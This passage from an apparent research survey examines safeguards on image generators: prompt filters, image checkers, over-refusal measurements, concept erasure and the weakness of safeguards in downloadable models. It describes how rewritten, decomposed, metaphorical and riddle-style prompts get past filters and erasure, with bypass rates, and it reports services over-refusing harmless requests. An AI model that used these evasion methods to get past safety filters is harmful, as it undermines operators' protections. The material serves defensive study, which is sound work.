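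Researchers can run the test without harmful content by using a lighthouse in place of a prohibited subject. They can give each version of the model three kinds of request: one that names the lighthouse, one that describes its parts, and one that only hints at it, such as "the tower whose lamp keeps ships off the rocks". They would report damaged images separately and count lighthouses only among the intact ones.

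The comparison between the plain request and the riddle is the important one. These invented results show how to read it:

| Model | Plain request | Riddle |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker encoder | 80% | 20% |
| Stronger encoder, if it improves only inference | 80% | 60% |
| Stronger encoder, if it makes the model draw everything better | 95% | 35% |

In the second row, the stronger encoder helps only when the model has to infer the subject, so comprehension must be the reason. In the third row, both kinds of request improve by 15 percentage points, which suggests a general improvement in drawing. Testing only riddles would show a higher success rate in both cases, without revealing which explanation was correct. The request that describes the parts would show whether better parsing has a separate effect.

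Researchers could study inference alone more cheaply by keeping a finished generator unchanged and having a language model rewrite each riddle before it reaches the generator. Any increase in lighthouse images would come from the language model's ability to name the subject, because the generator's training data, drawing ability and safety training would be the same with and without the rewriting.

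Neither version yet includes the ability to recognize a prohibited request, which could offset the other two. To add it, the researchers could use plain requests alone to train half the models to draw an ordinary tower whenever someone asks for a lighthouse. If the models with stronger encoders then avoid drawing a lighthouse in response to riddles more often than those with weaker encoders, better comprehension has made the safety training more effective. If they instead solve the riddles and draw the lighthouse, better comprehension has only made them easier to misuse.

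## Do filters that understand language better stop rewritten prompts?

Filters built from language models catch far more unsafe prompts than word lists do, but in the main test of complete systems, more than half of the fully rewritten prompts still got through. Some of these filters also block so many harmless requests that they are barely usable in a service. Checking the finished picture avoids the problem of wording, and the best image checkers are fairly accurate, but they often miss harm that depends on how people will use a picture or on the pictures shown with it.

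### How prompt checkers compare

Jin and colleagues tested prompt checkers on 10,000 harmless prompts and 3,750 unsafe ones. The published catch rates are consistent only if they also include the 2,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts discussed earlier. The middle column below excludes those prompts and was calculated from the published results for each category.

| Prompt checker | Unsafe prompts caught, as published | Unsafe prompts caught, without MMA-Diffusion | Harmless prompts blocked |
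|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 16% | 17% | 1.6% |
| DistilRoBERTa (small classifier) | 41% | 21% | 1.1% |
| DistilBERT (small classifier) | 63% | 46% | 2.2% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier (small classifier) | 83% | 77% | 14.6% |
| Microsoft Azure's moderation service | 32% | 17% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 44% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Google's moderation service | 76% | 74% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 79% | 13.8% |
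| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 77% | 69% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 89% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 87% | 84% | 28.7% |

Leaving out the MMA-Diffusion prompts roughly halves the catch rates of DistilRoBERTa and Azure's service but barely changes GPT-4o's. Several of the cheaper filters are apparently much better at spotting that attack than at recognizing unsafe requests in ordinary language.

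The best small classifier did almost as well as GPT-4o-mini, with a similar rate of false alarms. A filter evidently doesn't need a large language model to catch most requests that openly state their subject.

GPT-4o's advantage was greatest on subjects that require knowledge of the world. It caught 94 percent of prompts for political content or disinformation and 88 percent of those that infringed copyright. OpenAI's moderation service, which may not cover these subjects, caught 16 and 5 percent. The gap was smaller for sexual content, where GPT-4o caught 93 percent and the service caught 70 percent.

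A language model doesn't always make a good filter, though. Llama-Guard-3, which was built for moderation, caught none of the unsafe prompts and blocked none of the harmless ones. It did tend to score unsafe prompts higher than harmless ones, so the cut-off or the set-up may have caused the failure.

### Why most blocked prompts may be harmless

Jin and colleagues' collection has more than one unsafe prompt for every three harmless ones. Ordinary traffic presumably has far fewer, and this changes what a false alarm rate means in practice. If r is the share of prompts that are unsafe, t the share of unsafe prompts that the filter catches and f the share of harmless prompts that it blocks, then:

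share of blocked prompts that are unsafe = r·t / [r·t + (1 − r)·f]

If 1 percent of prompts are unsafe, 10,000 prompts include 100 unsafe ones, and GPT-4o-mini catches 79 of them. It also blocks 13.76 percent of the 9,900 harmless prompts, or about 1,362. Only 5.5 percent of the 1,441 blocked prompts are therefore unsafe, or 5.8 percent using the published catch rate of 84 percent. For GPT-4o, the share is 1.6 percent.

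OpenAI's moderation service would block only about 44 prompts, 30 of them unsafe, and would miss the other 70 unsafe prompts. GPT-4o-mini would need a false alarm rate of about 0.8 percent, with its catch rate unchanged, for half of the prompts it blocks to be unsafe.

When the researchers added a few examples to GPT-4o's instructions, its false alarm rate fell from 55 to 29 percent, while its catch rate fell by only about 5 points. The examples didn't change the model's knowledge of language, so a poor grasp of what the policy was supposed to forbid must have caused many of the false alarms.

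A newer model raised far fewer false alarms on an easier test. *AtelierEval* (2026), a study of how well people and language models write image prompts, used GPT-5.2 to check prompts. GPT-5.2 flagged 2 of 7,200, and a manual check found both harmless. But experts had designed the tasks to be safe, so the prompts were probably less risky than those in ordinary use, and the result doesn't show how many unsafe prompts GPT-5.2 would miss.

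### How often services refuse harmless requests

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures over-refusal with 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, including one for a tutorial on blowing things up with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the prompts and screened out harmful ones, and people checked a sample. Gemini then turned some of the harmless prompts into harmful counterparts.

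The table shows results for 1,800 of the harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful ones. An outcome counts as safe if the system refuses or the picture is harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an image checker | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
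| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

These refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the team kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused.

Systems that refused more harmless prompts generally handled harmful ones more safely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But DALL·E 3, when used through the developer interface, refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and still had more safe outcomes on harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues credit its text filter, which uses a language model. The ChatGPT version refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts, and they suspect that OpenAI gave the same filters a stricter policy there. If so, over-refusal depends at least as much on how strict a company's policy is as on how well its filter understands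 the prompt.

Some refusals seem to depend on a prompt's wording rather than its meaning. Among prompts about illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74 percent of the harmless ones and only 67 percent of the harmful ones. FLUX1.1 Pro also refused more of the harmless prompts, 72.5 percent compared with 58.4 percent of the harmful ones. In one pair of prompts, a service refused a smuggling scene in a video game but accepted one set in the real world.

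Cheng and colleagues also had Gemini reword the harmless prompts to avoid refusal. For those about illegal activities, this cut refusals by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT from 74 to 3 percent, but only 44 percent of the rewrites kept the original meaning. The method often replaces sensitive words with neutral ones, as rewriting attacks do. A filter that stops blocking a harmless prompt after such a change is probably also easy to fool with a harmful one.

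### Which attacks get past which filters

Zhang and colleagues, who built the T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark, tested several kinds of attack against several kinds of filter on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Without any filter or attack, 79 percent of their prompts produced a risky image. A word list cut this to 11.9 percent and a text classifier to 17.0 percent. The word list came mostly from the benchmark's own prompts, so it would do worse on others.

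MMA-Diffusion's nonsense tokens often got past the word list but were the least successful of the attacks against the classifier. The classifier works on embeddings, so it can detect invented words by the same similarity to the target prompt that lets them produce the intended picture.

Rewrites by language models did much better against the classifier, especially those from the metaphor attack, which several of the same researchers had developed. Metaphorical rewrites convey the subject through associations, so the text no longer resembles the unsafe examples a classifier learns from.

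A language model used as a filter should be more likely to follow those associations. In Jin and colleagues' tests of complete systems, however, DACA's decomposed prompts got past GPT-4o-mini and an image checker more than half the time. GPT-4o-mini alone catches 79 percent of openly worded requests, so decomposition makes requests harder for it to catch. Most of the prompts that got through produced harmless pictures. A perfect filter would block only the prompts that produce harmful ones, but the text gives it little basis for identifying them.

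### Checking the picture after the parts come together

If images of the Eiffel Tower are banned, a prompt can describe its latticework, arched legs and viewing platforms without naming it. An image checker doesn't have to infer the tower from that description, because it examines the picture the generator has already made. Rewording the prompt helps an attacker only if it changes the picture, and if the checker can no longer detect the tower, the attacker may not recognize it either.

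This works only if the checker recognizes what it sees. Jin and colleagues tested image checkers on 5,439 unsafe and 6,000 harmless pictures from ten generators:

| Image checker | Unsafe images caught | Harmless images blocked | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4% | 0.3% | 54% |
| Azure's moderation service | 21% | 0.1% | 63% |
| Q16 | 41% | 6.4% | 69% |
| LlavaGuard | 45% | 4.1% | 73% |
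| Multihead Detector | 54% | 4.2% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 2.9% | 92% |

GPT-4o was the best by a wide margin and blocked far fewer harmless images than harmless prompts. The researchers used an automatic harmfulness score to pick the prompts for the harmless images, so those images may have been unusually tame. The base-rate problem is smaller with images but remains. If 1 percent of images were unsafe, about 23 percent of the images GPT-4o blocked would be unsafe.

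Accuracy figures for image checkers don't carry over well from one collection to another. OpenAI's service caught only 4 percent of the unsafe images here, but *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* found that its results matched human judgments on 89.2 percent of a different sample of 400 images, compared with only 59 percent for Stable Diffusion's own checker. The two studies may have covered different subjects or used different versions of the service. Results also differ between checkers on the same images. When Friedrich and colleagues ran four checkers on 7.94 million training images, LlavaGuard flagged 1.2 percent and Llama Guard 3 flagged 12.8 percent.

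Many older checkers detect only certain subjects. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a detector for sexual images cut the rate of explicit pictures from 97.6 to 17.2 percent but left the rate of trademarked logos at 73.7 percent. Another checker, Q16, cut the rate of bloody images from 67.6 to 18.0 percent but lowered the rate of explicit ones only from 97.6 to 83.4 percent. Combining both checkers with the two text filters reduced the average risk to 8.9 percent, lower than any of the four achieved alone.

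### Pictures that are harmful only under some rules

Companies have different rules, so a checker may recognize everything in a picture and still apply the wrong rule. A children's site might ban a medical drawing that a nursing school needs. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving checkers one image and one set of rules at a time. Nearly all of the 265 images were acceptable under some sets of rules and prohibited under others.

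| Checker | Correct decisions | Both decisions correct when the rules changed | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51% | 2% | 0.3 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 46% | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 51% | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78% | 72% | 0.2 s |
| People | 89% | not measured | not measured |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so Llama Guard 4 hardly used the rules. The middle column covers pairs of questions about the same image, which was allowed in one question and prohibited in the other. A checker that always blocks anything risky gets only one right, so it fails the pair.

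Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard-7B, a small model, on such pairs. On average it was faster and more accurate than the large commercial models, but on rules unlike those in its training it was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A company might therefore prefer the small model if its rules are stable and a general model if they change often. Making the small model reason step by step before answering lowered its accuracy.

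### Harm that depends on what a picture is for

A picture of a forged ticket can do harm even though it shows nothing objectionable. Zhu and colleagues, whose FVH-Bench measures this kind of harm, tested image checkers on 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of the same types. Five checkers built for moderation caught between 1.6 and 44 percent of the harmful pictures when given only the image. Giving Llama Guard 4 the prompt as well raised its rate from 14.6 to 43 percent, so the prompt can still help detect harm after the picture has been generated.

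GPT-5.4 caught 62.6 percent using a general safety policy, and 90.8 percent when it checked separate conditions for each way a picture can serve a harmful purpose. It checked whether the relevant content was present, whether the harm was substantial, whether the picture supported that harm, and whether context made the picture harmless, such as a clear label on a training example. With the same change, the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 49.8 to 80.4 percent.

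The gain is large for a method that averages only about 1.6 model calls per image. But the conditions follow the same five categories the researchers used to write the benchmark, which gives the method an advantage it wouldn't have with unfamiliar kinds of misuse. The method blocked none of the 200 harmless pictures, but with so small a sample, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

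### Checking an instruction and a picture together

Services that edit uploaded pictures need to consider the instruction and the picture together. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, paired each of 660 safe and unsafe pictures with nine instructions. Google's and OpenAI's systems blocked 87 and 82 percent of the harmful instructions, with almost no difference between safe and unsafe pictures. When the instruction was neutral, such as improving the image quality, they blocked only 24 and 22 percent of the edits to unsafe pictures.

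Whether a service should refuse to sharpen an unsafe picture is debatable. Both systems refused about a fifth of the requests to hide or blur sensitive content in an unsafe picture, which is harder to defend. Google's system blocked 14.0 percent of all the edits it should have allowed, and OpenAI's blocked 11.5 percent.

Sexual content was the main exception, because there the picture did affect the filter's decision. Google's system allowed 65 percent of edits to safe pictures in that category but only 24 percent of edits to unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues think this reflects the long history of research on detecting sexual images. The result is somewhat encouraging for preventing nudification, but such an edit may start from a harmless photograph, and then the filter has to judge the instruction or the result.

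### Filters that work out the intent of a request

One way to deal with indirect prompts is to make them direct before checking them. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes an image model with a language model in front of it that can turn "the animal that lays eggs and produces milk" into a concrete subject. Once the prompt names a platypus, even a word list that bans the term could block it. The language model also identifies unsafe requests and cleans them up.

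This should work well for riddles, because the system has to solve them anyway. It is less certain to work for decomposition, because the rewriter can pass on a description of the parts without naming the subject. Nearly all of Deng and Chen's summaries still passed, which suggests that restating a prompt doesn't necessarily reveal what it is about.

*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents VALOR, a system that rewrites flagged prompts instead of refusing them. VALOR checks for blocked words, similarity to known unsafe phrases and inappropriate combinations, such as a parliament and pole dancing. It also analyses the grammar of prompts that prohibit something, since image models handle negation badly. If any check flags the prompt, a language model writes a safer version. If the resulting picture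 is still unsafe, VALOR tries again in a safer style, such as an illustration.

On a set of jailbreak prompts, VALOR with the small language model Llama-3.2-3B raised the share of safe images from 72.2 to 94.7 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 67.9 to 90.7 percent for version 1.4. In a separate test of prompts with ambiguous intent, the Llama version was right at least 98.9 percent of the time, while a version with the smaller Qwen1.5-1.8B missed about a third of the unsafe prompts.

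The jailbreak prompts came from SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and two other attacks that alter or add individual words, so the result is little evidence about fluent rewrites. VALOR also uses its language model only after one of the simpler checks flags a prompt. A careful decomposition might pass all of those checks and never reach the language model, the part of the system that understands language best. Users may also receive a picture that differs from the one they wanted.

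Other filters examine the whole conversation. Suppose one picture shows a full biscuit jar, and the next shows a lighthouse keeper beside the same jar, now empty. Together, the pictures suggest that the keeper emptied it, though neither does alone. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studied hateful stories built this way from two to five ordinary-looking scenes. Five recent image models from Google and OpenAI produced all of a story's pictures in 94 to 98 percent of attempts, and people judged 80 to 99 percent of the completed stories hateful.

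Existing checkers did poorly even when given all the pictures in a story at once. Q16 caught 34.9 percent of the hateful stories, Llama Guard 4 caught 1.4 percent, and LlavaGuard caught none. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model, caught 67.5 percent.

Leng and colleagues then used the same Gemini model to monitor the conversation. Before each new picture, it read all the user's prompts so far and stopped the session if together they amounted to something hateful. It caught 97.3 percent of the hateful stories, or 92.6 percent when the user supplied the first picture. Since the model was the same, the improvement must come from what it was given to read. The prompts apparently state relationships between scenes that are easy to overlook in the pictures. The Eiffel Tower example is the opposite case, because the text conceals something that is visible in the picture.

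The prompt-only monitor stopped 2 of 110 harmless stories, which the researchers had made to resemble the hateful ones. With so few stories, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 6 percent. If 1 percent of all sessions were hateful, about a third of the sessions the monitor stopped would be hateful at the measured false alarm rate of 1.8 percent. The researchers also wrote each prompt to look harmless by itself but did not try to disguise the whole sequence. An attacker who knew about the monitor could also disguise the connection between the scenes or spread them over several conversations.

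## Can the image model itself be made to resist?

A filter leaves the image generator unchanged, so a prompt that gets past it reaches a model that can still draw the prohibited picture. Developers can also try to change what the model draws. This should work well against rewritten prompts, because a model that had lost the ability to draw a lighthouse couldn't draw one however the user described it. But most existing methods only weaken the connection between certain words and certain pictures, so a description in other words can still produce the picture.

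### Steering the picture away from a subject

At each step, a diffusion model normally predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then amplifies the difference. The simplest safeguard, a negative prompt, replaces the empty prompt with a description of the unwanted subject:

ε̃ = ε(z, n, t) + α · [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, n, t)]

Here n is the embedding of the negative prompt, and the other symbols mean the same as before. In the earlier example, the lighthouse prompt gave a prediction of 0.3 for one cell of the grid, α was 5, and the system used 0.7. If the negative prompt is "lighthouse" and gives 0.28 for that cell, the system uses 0.28 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.38. The two prompts describe nearly the same thing, so there is little difference to amplify.

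Safe Latent Diffusion, from the team that built I2P, keeps the empty prompt and adds a third prediction for a text that lists unsafe subjects. When the picture moves toward those subjects, the method pushes the prediction away from them. Neither method changes the model's weights, so a developer can cover a new subject by editing a list. But the push may be too weak or come too late. In the metaphor study described earlier, more than half of the metaphorical prompts still produced prohibited images from a steered version of Stable Diffusion.

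### Editing and retraining the weights

Concept erasure changes the model itself. The quickest methods edit the cross-attention layers, the part of the denoising network that takes in the prompt's embedding. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, a benchmark of concept erasure, describe one such method, UCE, as mapping the unwanted concept to an unrelated one. Each of these layers multiplies the embedding by a matrix W, and the result influences what the network draws. To make the word "lighthouse" produce a tree, the developer looks for a new matrix W′ that satisfies these conditions as closely as possible:

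W′ · c(lighthouse) ≈ W · c(tree)

W′ · c(k) ≈ W · c(k) for every concept k that the model should keep

A computer can calculate this edit directly, without training the model on any images. In tests by Wei and colleagues, UCE took about 47 seconds to erase an everyday object. RECE repeats this kind of edit after searching for embeddings that still produce the unwanted concept, and SPEED is designed to better preserve other concepts.

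Retraining takes longer. In Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the developer gives the model a noisy picture and the name of the unwanted subject. The developer then compares the model's prediction with its prediction for an empty prompt and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the model responds to the name almost as if the user had typed nothing. MACE trains a small set of extra weights for each subject and then combines them. TRCE changes both how the model uses the text and how it forms the picture. SafetyDPO trains the model on pairs of safe and unsafe pictures to make it more likely to produce safe ones.

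### Why a description can still work after erasure

A model learns to draw lighthouses from many captions, some of which don't use the word "lighthouse". Suppose for simplicity that an embedding has three numbers, and the matrix turns them into one number, the strength of the instruction to draw a lighthouse. "Lighthouse" is (1, 0, 0), "tree" is (0, 1, 0), and "the tower whose lamp keeps ships off the rocks" is (0.3, 0, 0.9). The matrix gives the first and third numbers a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. "Lighthouse" then has a strength of 1, "tree" has 0, and the description of the tower has 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2.

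An edit that sets the first weight to 0 makes "lighthouse" equivalent to "tree", as the developer wanted. But the riddle still has a strength of 0.9, because the edit removed only one way of prompting the picture, not the model's ability to draw it.

Wei and colleagues measured this effect on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 79 kinds of everyday object. After erasing each object, they requested it by name and with long descriptions that avoided the name. One description of a dog mentioned a loyal companion with a wagging tail. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how often the erased object still appeared.

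| Method | Request by name | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 94.3% | 76.8% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% |

MACE almost completely stopped the model from generating an object when the prompt named it, but nearly a third of the images from long descriptions still showed the object. The descriptions were much less effective than before erasure, so erasure affected more than the model's response to the name.

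Unsafe content was harder to remove. Without erasure, 39.4 percent of the images from long descriptions contained it, and the three methods reduced this only to between 29.3 and 34.5 percent. Erasing one subject also made the model worse at drawing related ones, such as motorbikes after bicycles were erased. After MACE erased an object, the model drew unrelated objects correctly 91.6 percent of the time but similar ones only 79.4 percent.

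An image model's poor comprehension can make erasure look more effective than it is, as the celebrity results show. Even without erasure, Stable Diffusion drew the right person from a long description only 7.5 percent of the time, so almost any erasure method would seem to block descriptions. A model that interpreted such descriptions correctly would be a much harder test.

Some methods do affect prompts that avoid the name. *SHIFT* (2026), which steers a newer type of generator by changing its internal calculations, applied the direction it had learned for Snoopy to prompts such as "Charlie Brown's dog". The pictures' CLIP similarity to "Snoopy" fell from 24.55 to 17.01 for these prompts, and from 28.01 to 14.38 when the prompt used the name. However, all three indirect prompts mentioned Peanuts, its creator or another character. They are closer to nicknames than to a description of a white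 dog with black ears, so the result is weak evidence about decomposition. Other researchers have attacked models and recovered concepts that the developers had tried to erase.

### Nine defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences with prompts from T2I-RiskyPrompt. Three steered the model (negative prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE), three edited its weights (UCE, RECE and SPEED), and three retrained it (MACE, TRCE and SafetyDPO). The researchers used eight of the benchmark's 14 subcategories, leaving out subtler ones such as political metaphor because existing defences target explicit visual content. Each defence had to cover sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content at once.

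The results varied considerably by category, as the editing methods show. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of two images was risky.

| Category | No defence | UCE | RECE | SPEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 74.2% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 36.4% |
| Copyrighted cartoon characters | 82.6% | 54.5% | Model unusable | 85.4% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 23.9% | Model unusable | 20.1% |

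SPEED worked well for political figures but did nothing to stop cartoon characters. A list of cartoon characters covers many unrelated designs, and each character can appear in many forms, so a single edit has to remove a lot. Retraining worked better for cartoon characters, with a best result of 15.7 percent.

No method was best at everything. TRCE was effective on sexual content, where the pictures look relatively similar, while MACE and SafetyDPO were better on violent, disturbing and illegal content, which is more varied. Steering and editing often work on a single subject, but they generally did worse than retraining when they had to cover all four categories at once. A method that works on one subject may therefore not work as well for a company that wants to prohibit a dozen.

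Stronger protection also tended to make harmless pictures worse. The researchers generated pictures for 3,000 ordinary captions and used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched the captions. The original model scored 30.97. Among the defences against the four unsafe categories, MACE scored 25.08 and RECE 28.35, while six of the others scored between 29.65 and 30.00. TRCE scored 30.48, so good protection in at least one category doesn't have to make harmless pictures much worse.

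Because the benchmark consists mostly of open requests, the test provides little evidence about rewritten prompts.

### Retraining the text encoder

Another option is to leave the image network alone and retrain the text encoder. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, used 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from a prompt-sharing website. Their training minimizes this quantity:

(average change in the embeddings of safe prompts) − λ × (average change in the embeddings of unsafe prompts)

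The first term keeps harmless prompts working as before. The second rewards the encoder for moving the embeddings of unsafe prompts, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The direction of the move matters more than the distance. In one experiment, rotating the embeddings removed 99.3 percent of the nudity in the resulting images, while lengthening them by a similar amount removed only 35.7 percent.

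SafeText dealt only with nudity, measured by the number of exposed body parts that the detector NudeNet found. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, that number fell by 98.7 to 99.4 percent for ordinary unsafe prompts and by 98.4 to 100 percent for adversarial ones. Harmless pictures changed less than with any of the six other methods compared. On five related models, the number fell by at least 90 percent for both kinds of prompt.

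The adversarial prompts came from SneakyPrompt, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, which replace words or search for strings of tokens. The ordinary prompts included fluent sentences, but none of the three attacks uses a language model to rewrite the whole description. Such rewrites are difficult for SafeText because it trains the encoder to preserve the embeddings of safe prompts. A prompt that describes the Eiffel Tower only as iron latticework, arched legs and viewing platforms resembles those safe prompts.

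Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, take a different approach. They pair each prompt that contains the unwanted concept with a similar one that doesn't, such as "a lighthouse on a cliff" and "a tree on a cliff". A second network learns to tell the two kinds of embedding apart, while the text encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The researchers also proved a limit on the remaining risk:

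risk with concept prompts ≤ risk with other prompts + gap

The risk is the chance that the picture shows the concept. The gap is how much more often the best possible classifier would flag the concept prompts than the other prompts. If it flagged 70 percent of the lighthouse prompts and 60 percent of the tree prompts, the gap would be 10 percentage points, so the lighthouse prompts could produce a lighthouse at most 10 points more often than the tree prompts.

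The limit is useful, but it applies only to the kinds of prompt that the researchers compare, so it doesn't cover a rewrite unlike any of them. The network used in the training may also miss differences that the best possible classifier would find. The underlying conflict, as Farashah and colleagues explain, is that a strong change to the model damages results for harmless prompts, while a change that carefully protects those results leaves loopholes for adversarial prompts.

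### Working on one prompt at a time

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang et al., 2025) leaves all the weights unchanged and checks each prompt's embedding. CLIP adds a token to the end of every prompt, whose embedding summarizes the text. A small classifier uses this embedding to label the prompt safe or unsafe. If the prompt is unsafe, SafeGuider tries removing different combinations of words until the embedding is classified as safe but remains similar to the original. The generator then makes an image from the remaining words, so the user gets a picture instead of a refusal.

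The following table shows how often sexual prompts got past the classifier, and how much nudity the full system removed from the pictures.

| Test prompts | Passed the classifier | Reduction in exposed body parts |
|---|---|---|
| META (mostly fluent) | 2.05% | 86.6% |
| I2P (mostly fluent) | 5.48% | 83.3% |
| SneakyPrompt | 2.78% | 88.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1.12% | 93.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.01% | 81.7% |
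| P4D (token search) | 0.46% | 82.6% |

The second column is less impressive than the first. For example, almost all the Ring-A-Bell prompts triggered the safeguard, but about 18 percent of the exposed body parts remained. Refusing those prompts would have been safer than repairing them.

Unlike the tests of SafeText's resistance to attacks, these adversarial sets included fluent prompts with euphemisms and indirect wording. But the classifier had trained on other prompts from META, and the tests didn't include decomposition or the metaphor attack. The good result on I2P is also hard to interpret, because the audit described earlier rejected most of that set's sexual labels. A classifier that flags nearly everything originally labeled sexual may partly be detecting something other than sexual content.

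The classifier may be relying on the style of the prompts. The harmless examples in training and testing came from collections of picture captions, while many of the unsafe ones came from users of image generators, who often add artists' names and lists of visual effects. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.15 to 0.70 percent of the captions, but it could flag a much larger share of harmless prompts from real users.

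Qi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how SafeGuider worked. The best attack produced a harmful image from 1.84 percent of prompts, because changes that made a prompt look safe usually made the image safe too. This is encouraging, but the attacker searched for strings of tokens, and a language model that rewrites the whole description might be better at making a prompt look safe while still getting a harmful image.

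### Models with newer text encoders

Much of this work relies on the design of early Stable Diffusion, where text enters the image network through separate layers. In FLUX, text and image tokens influence each other in both directions. *ForceForget* (2026) explains that its safety component therefore can't be attached to FLUX without modification. Z-Image, which uses the language model Qwen3 as its encoder, processes text and image tokens as one sequence. According to *Z-Erase* (2026), even erasure methods adapted to FLUX don't transfer directly to this design.

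*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) shows that some older methods transfer poorly. It ran the violent prompts from T2I-RiskyPrompt on fast versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which both have a T5 encoder alongside CLIP. The table gives the rate of violent images according to the image classifier Q16.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | FLUX Schnell |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.4% | 59.7% |
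| SPEED | 54.7% | 57.3% |
| UCE | 52.9% | 55.2% |
| ESD | 51.5% | 53.7% |
| EraseAnything | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| DICE | 22.2% | 31.7% |

UCE halved the rate of violence on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the test by Zhang and colleagues, but it barely helped here. The studies used different judges, so only the changes within each study can be compared. Better language understanding may explain the difference, but so may the very few steps these models take to generate a picture, since this study found that using fewer steps raises the unsafe rate. DICE, the study's own method, did much better, so how well erasure works on newer models depends at least partly on whether the method is designed for them.

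*FlowErase-RL* (2026) addresses the same problem by training FLUX with rewards for leaving out the unwanted concept, and reports results close to or better than those of earlier methods. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) instead changes the layer that passes text to Z-Image's generator, but its only evidence for that model is example pictures.

A language model can also supply the safeguard. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 pairs of prompts, each pair describing almost the same scene in a safe and an unsafe version. They averaged the differences between the paired embeddings to get a direction from unsafe to safe. They then used only harmless prompts to learn how to translate the language models' embeddings into those of an image generator's text encoder, and added the translated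 direction to the embedding of every prompt.

Ring-A-Bell uses the same arithmetic for the opposite purpose, adding a direction toward the forbidden concept. Poppi and colleagues tested their version on FLUX, Qwen-Image and Z-Image, and report that it reduced successful attacks about as well as directions learned from unsafe prompts on the image model itself. The method changes every prompt, so it doesn't have to detect unsafe rewrites first. But this means it also changes harmless prompts, and a direction learned from openly unsafe wording may not properly correct a prompt that uses metaphor.

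Multimodal language models that generate images themselves need broader training. *EAR* (2025), which erases concepts from such models, argues that training on a single word such as the concept's name isn't enough, because many other prompts can lead a language model to the same concept. A model that reasons before it draws could in principle work out that the tower with the lamp is a lighthouse and decline to draw it. The best evidence so far that this can help comes from OpenAI's own tests, in which thinking mode broke policy much less often than standard mode, although OpenAI hasn't published a separate result for fluent rewrites.

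### When users can change the weights

All of these safeguards are weaker in a model that people can download. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) points out that anyone with the code and weights can remove both steering and filters. SafeGuider has the same weakness. SafeText and TEA change weights, but only in the text encoder, so a user who has the original encoder can put it back.

Erasure within the image network is harder to undo, but ordinary use can weaken it. People often train open models further to add a personal style or a particular object. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) found that this extra training can weaken or even reverse erasure, because parts of the network move back toward their original state. The paper proposes SHACE, a method that finds the parts most important for stability and leaves them unchanged during erasure. With SHACE, erased concepts were harder to recover in a range of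 later training set-ups.

Removing unsafe images before the original training avoids the need to suppress something the model has already learned. But a user can later train the model on such images, and it may produce unsafe images even without that, as the filtered model that Friedrich and colleagues trained still could. These methods can make misuse of an open model slower and more expensive, but they can't give the developer the control that a hosted service allows.
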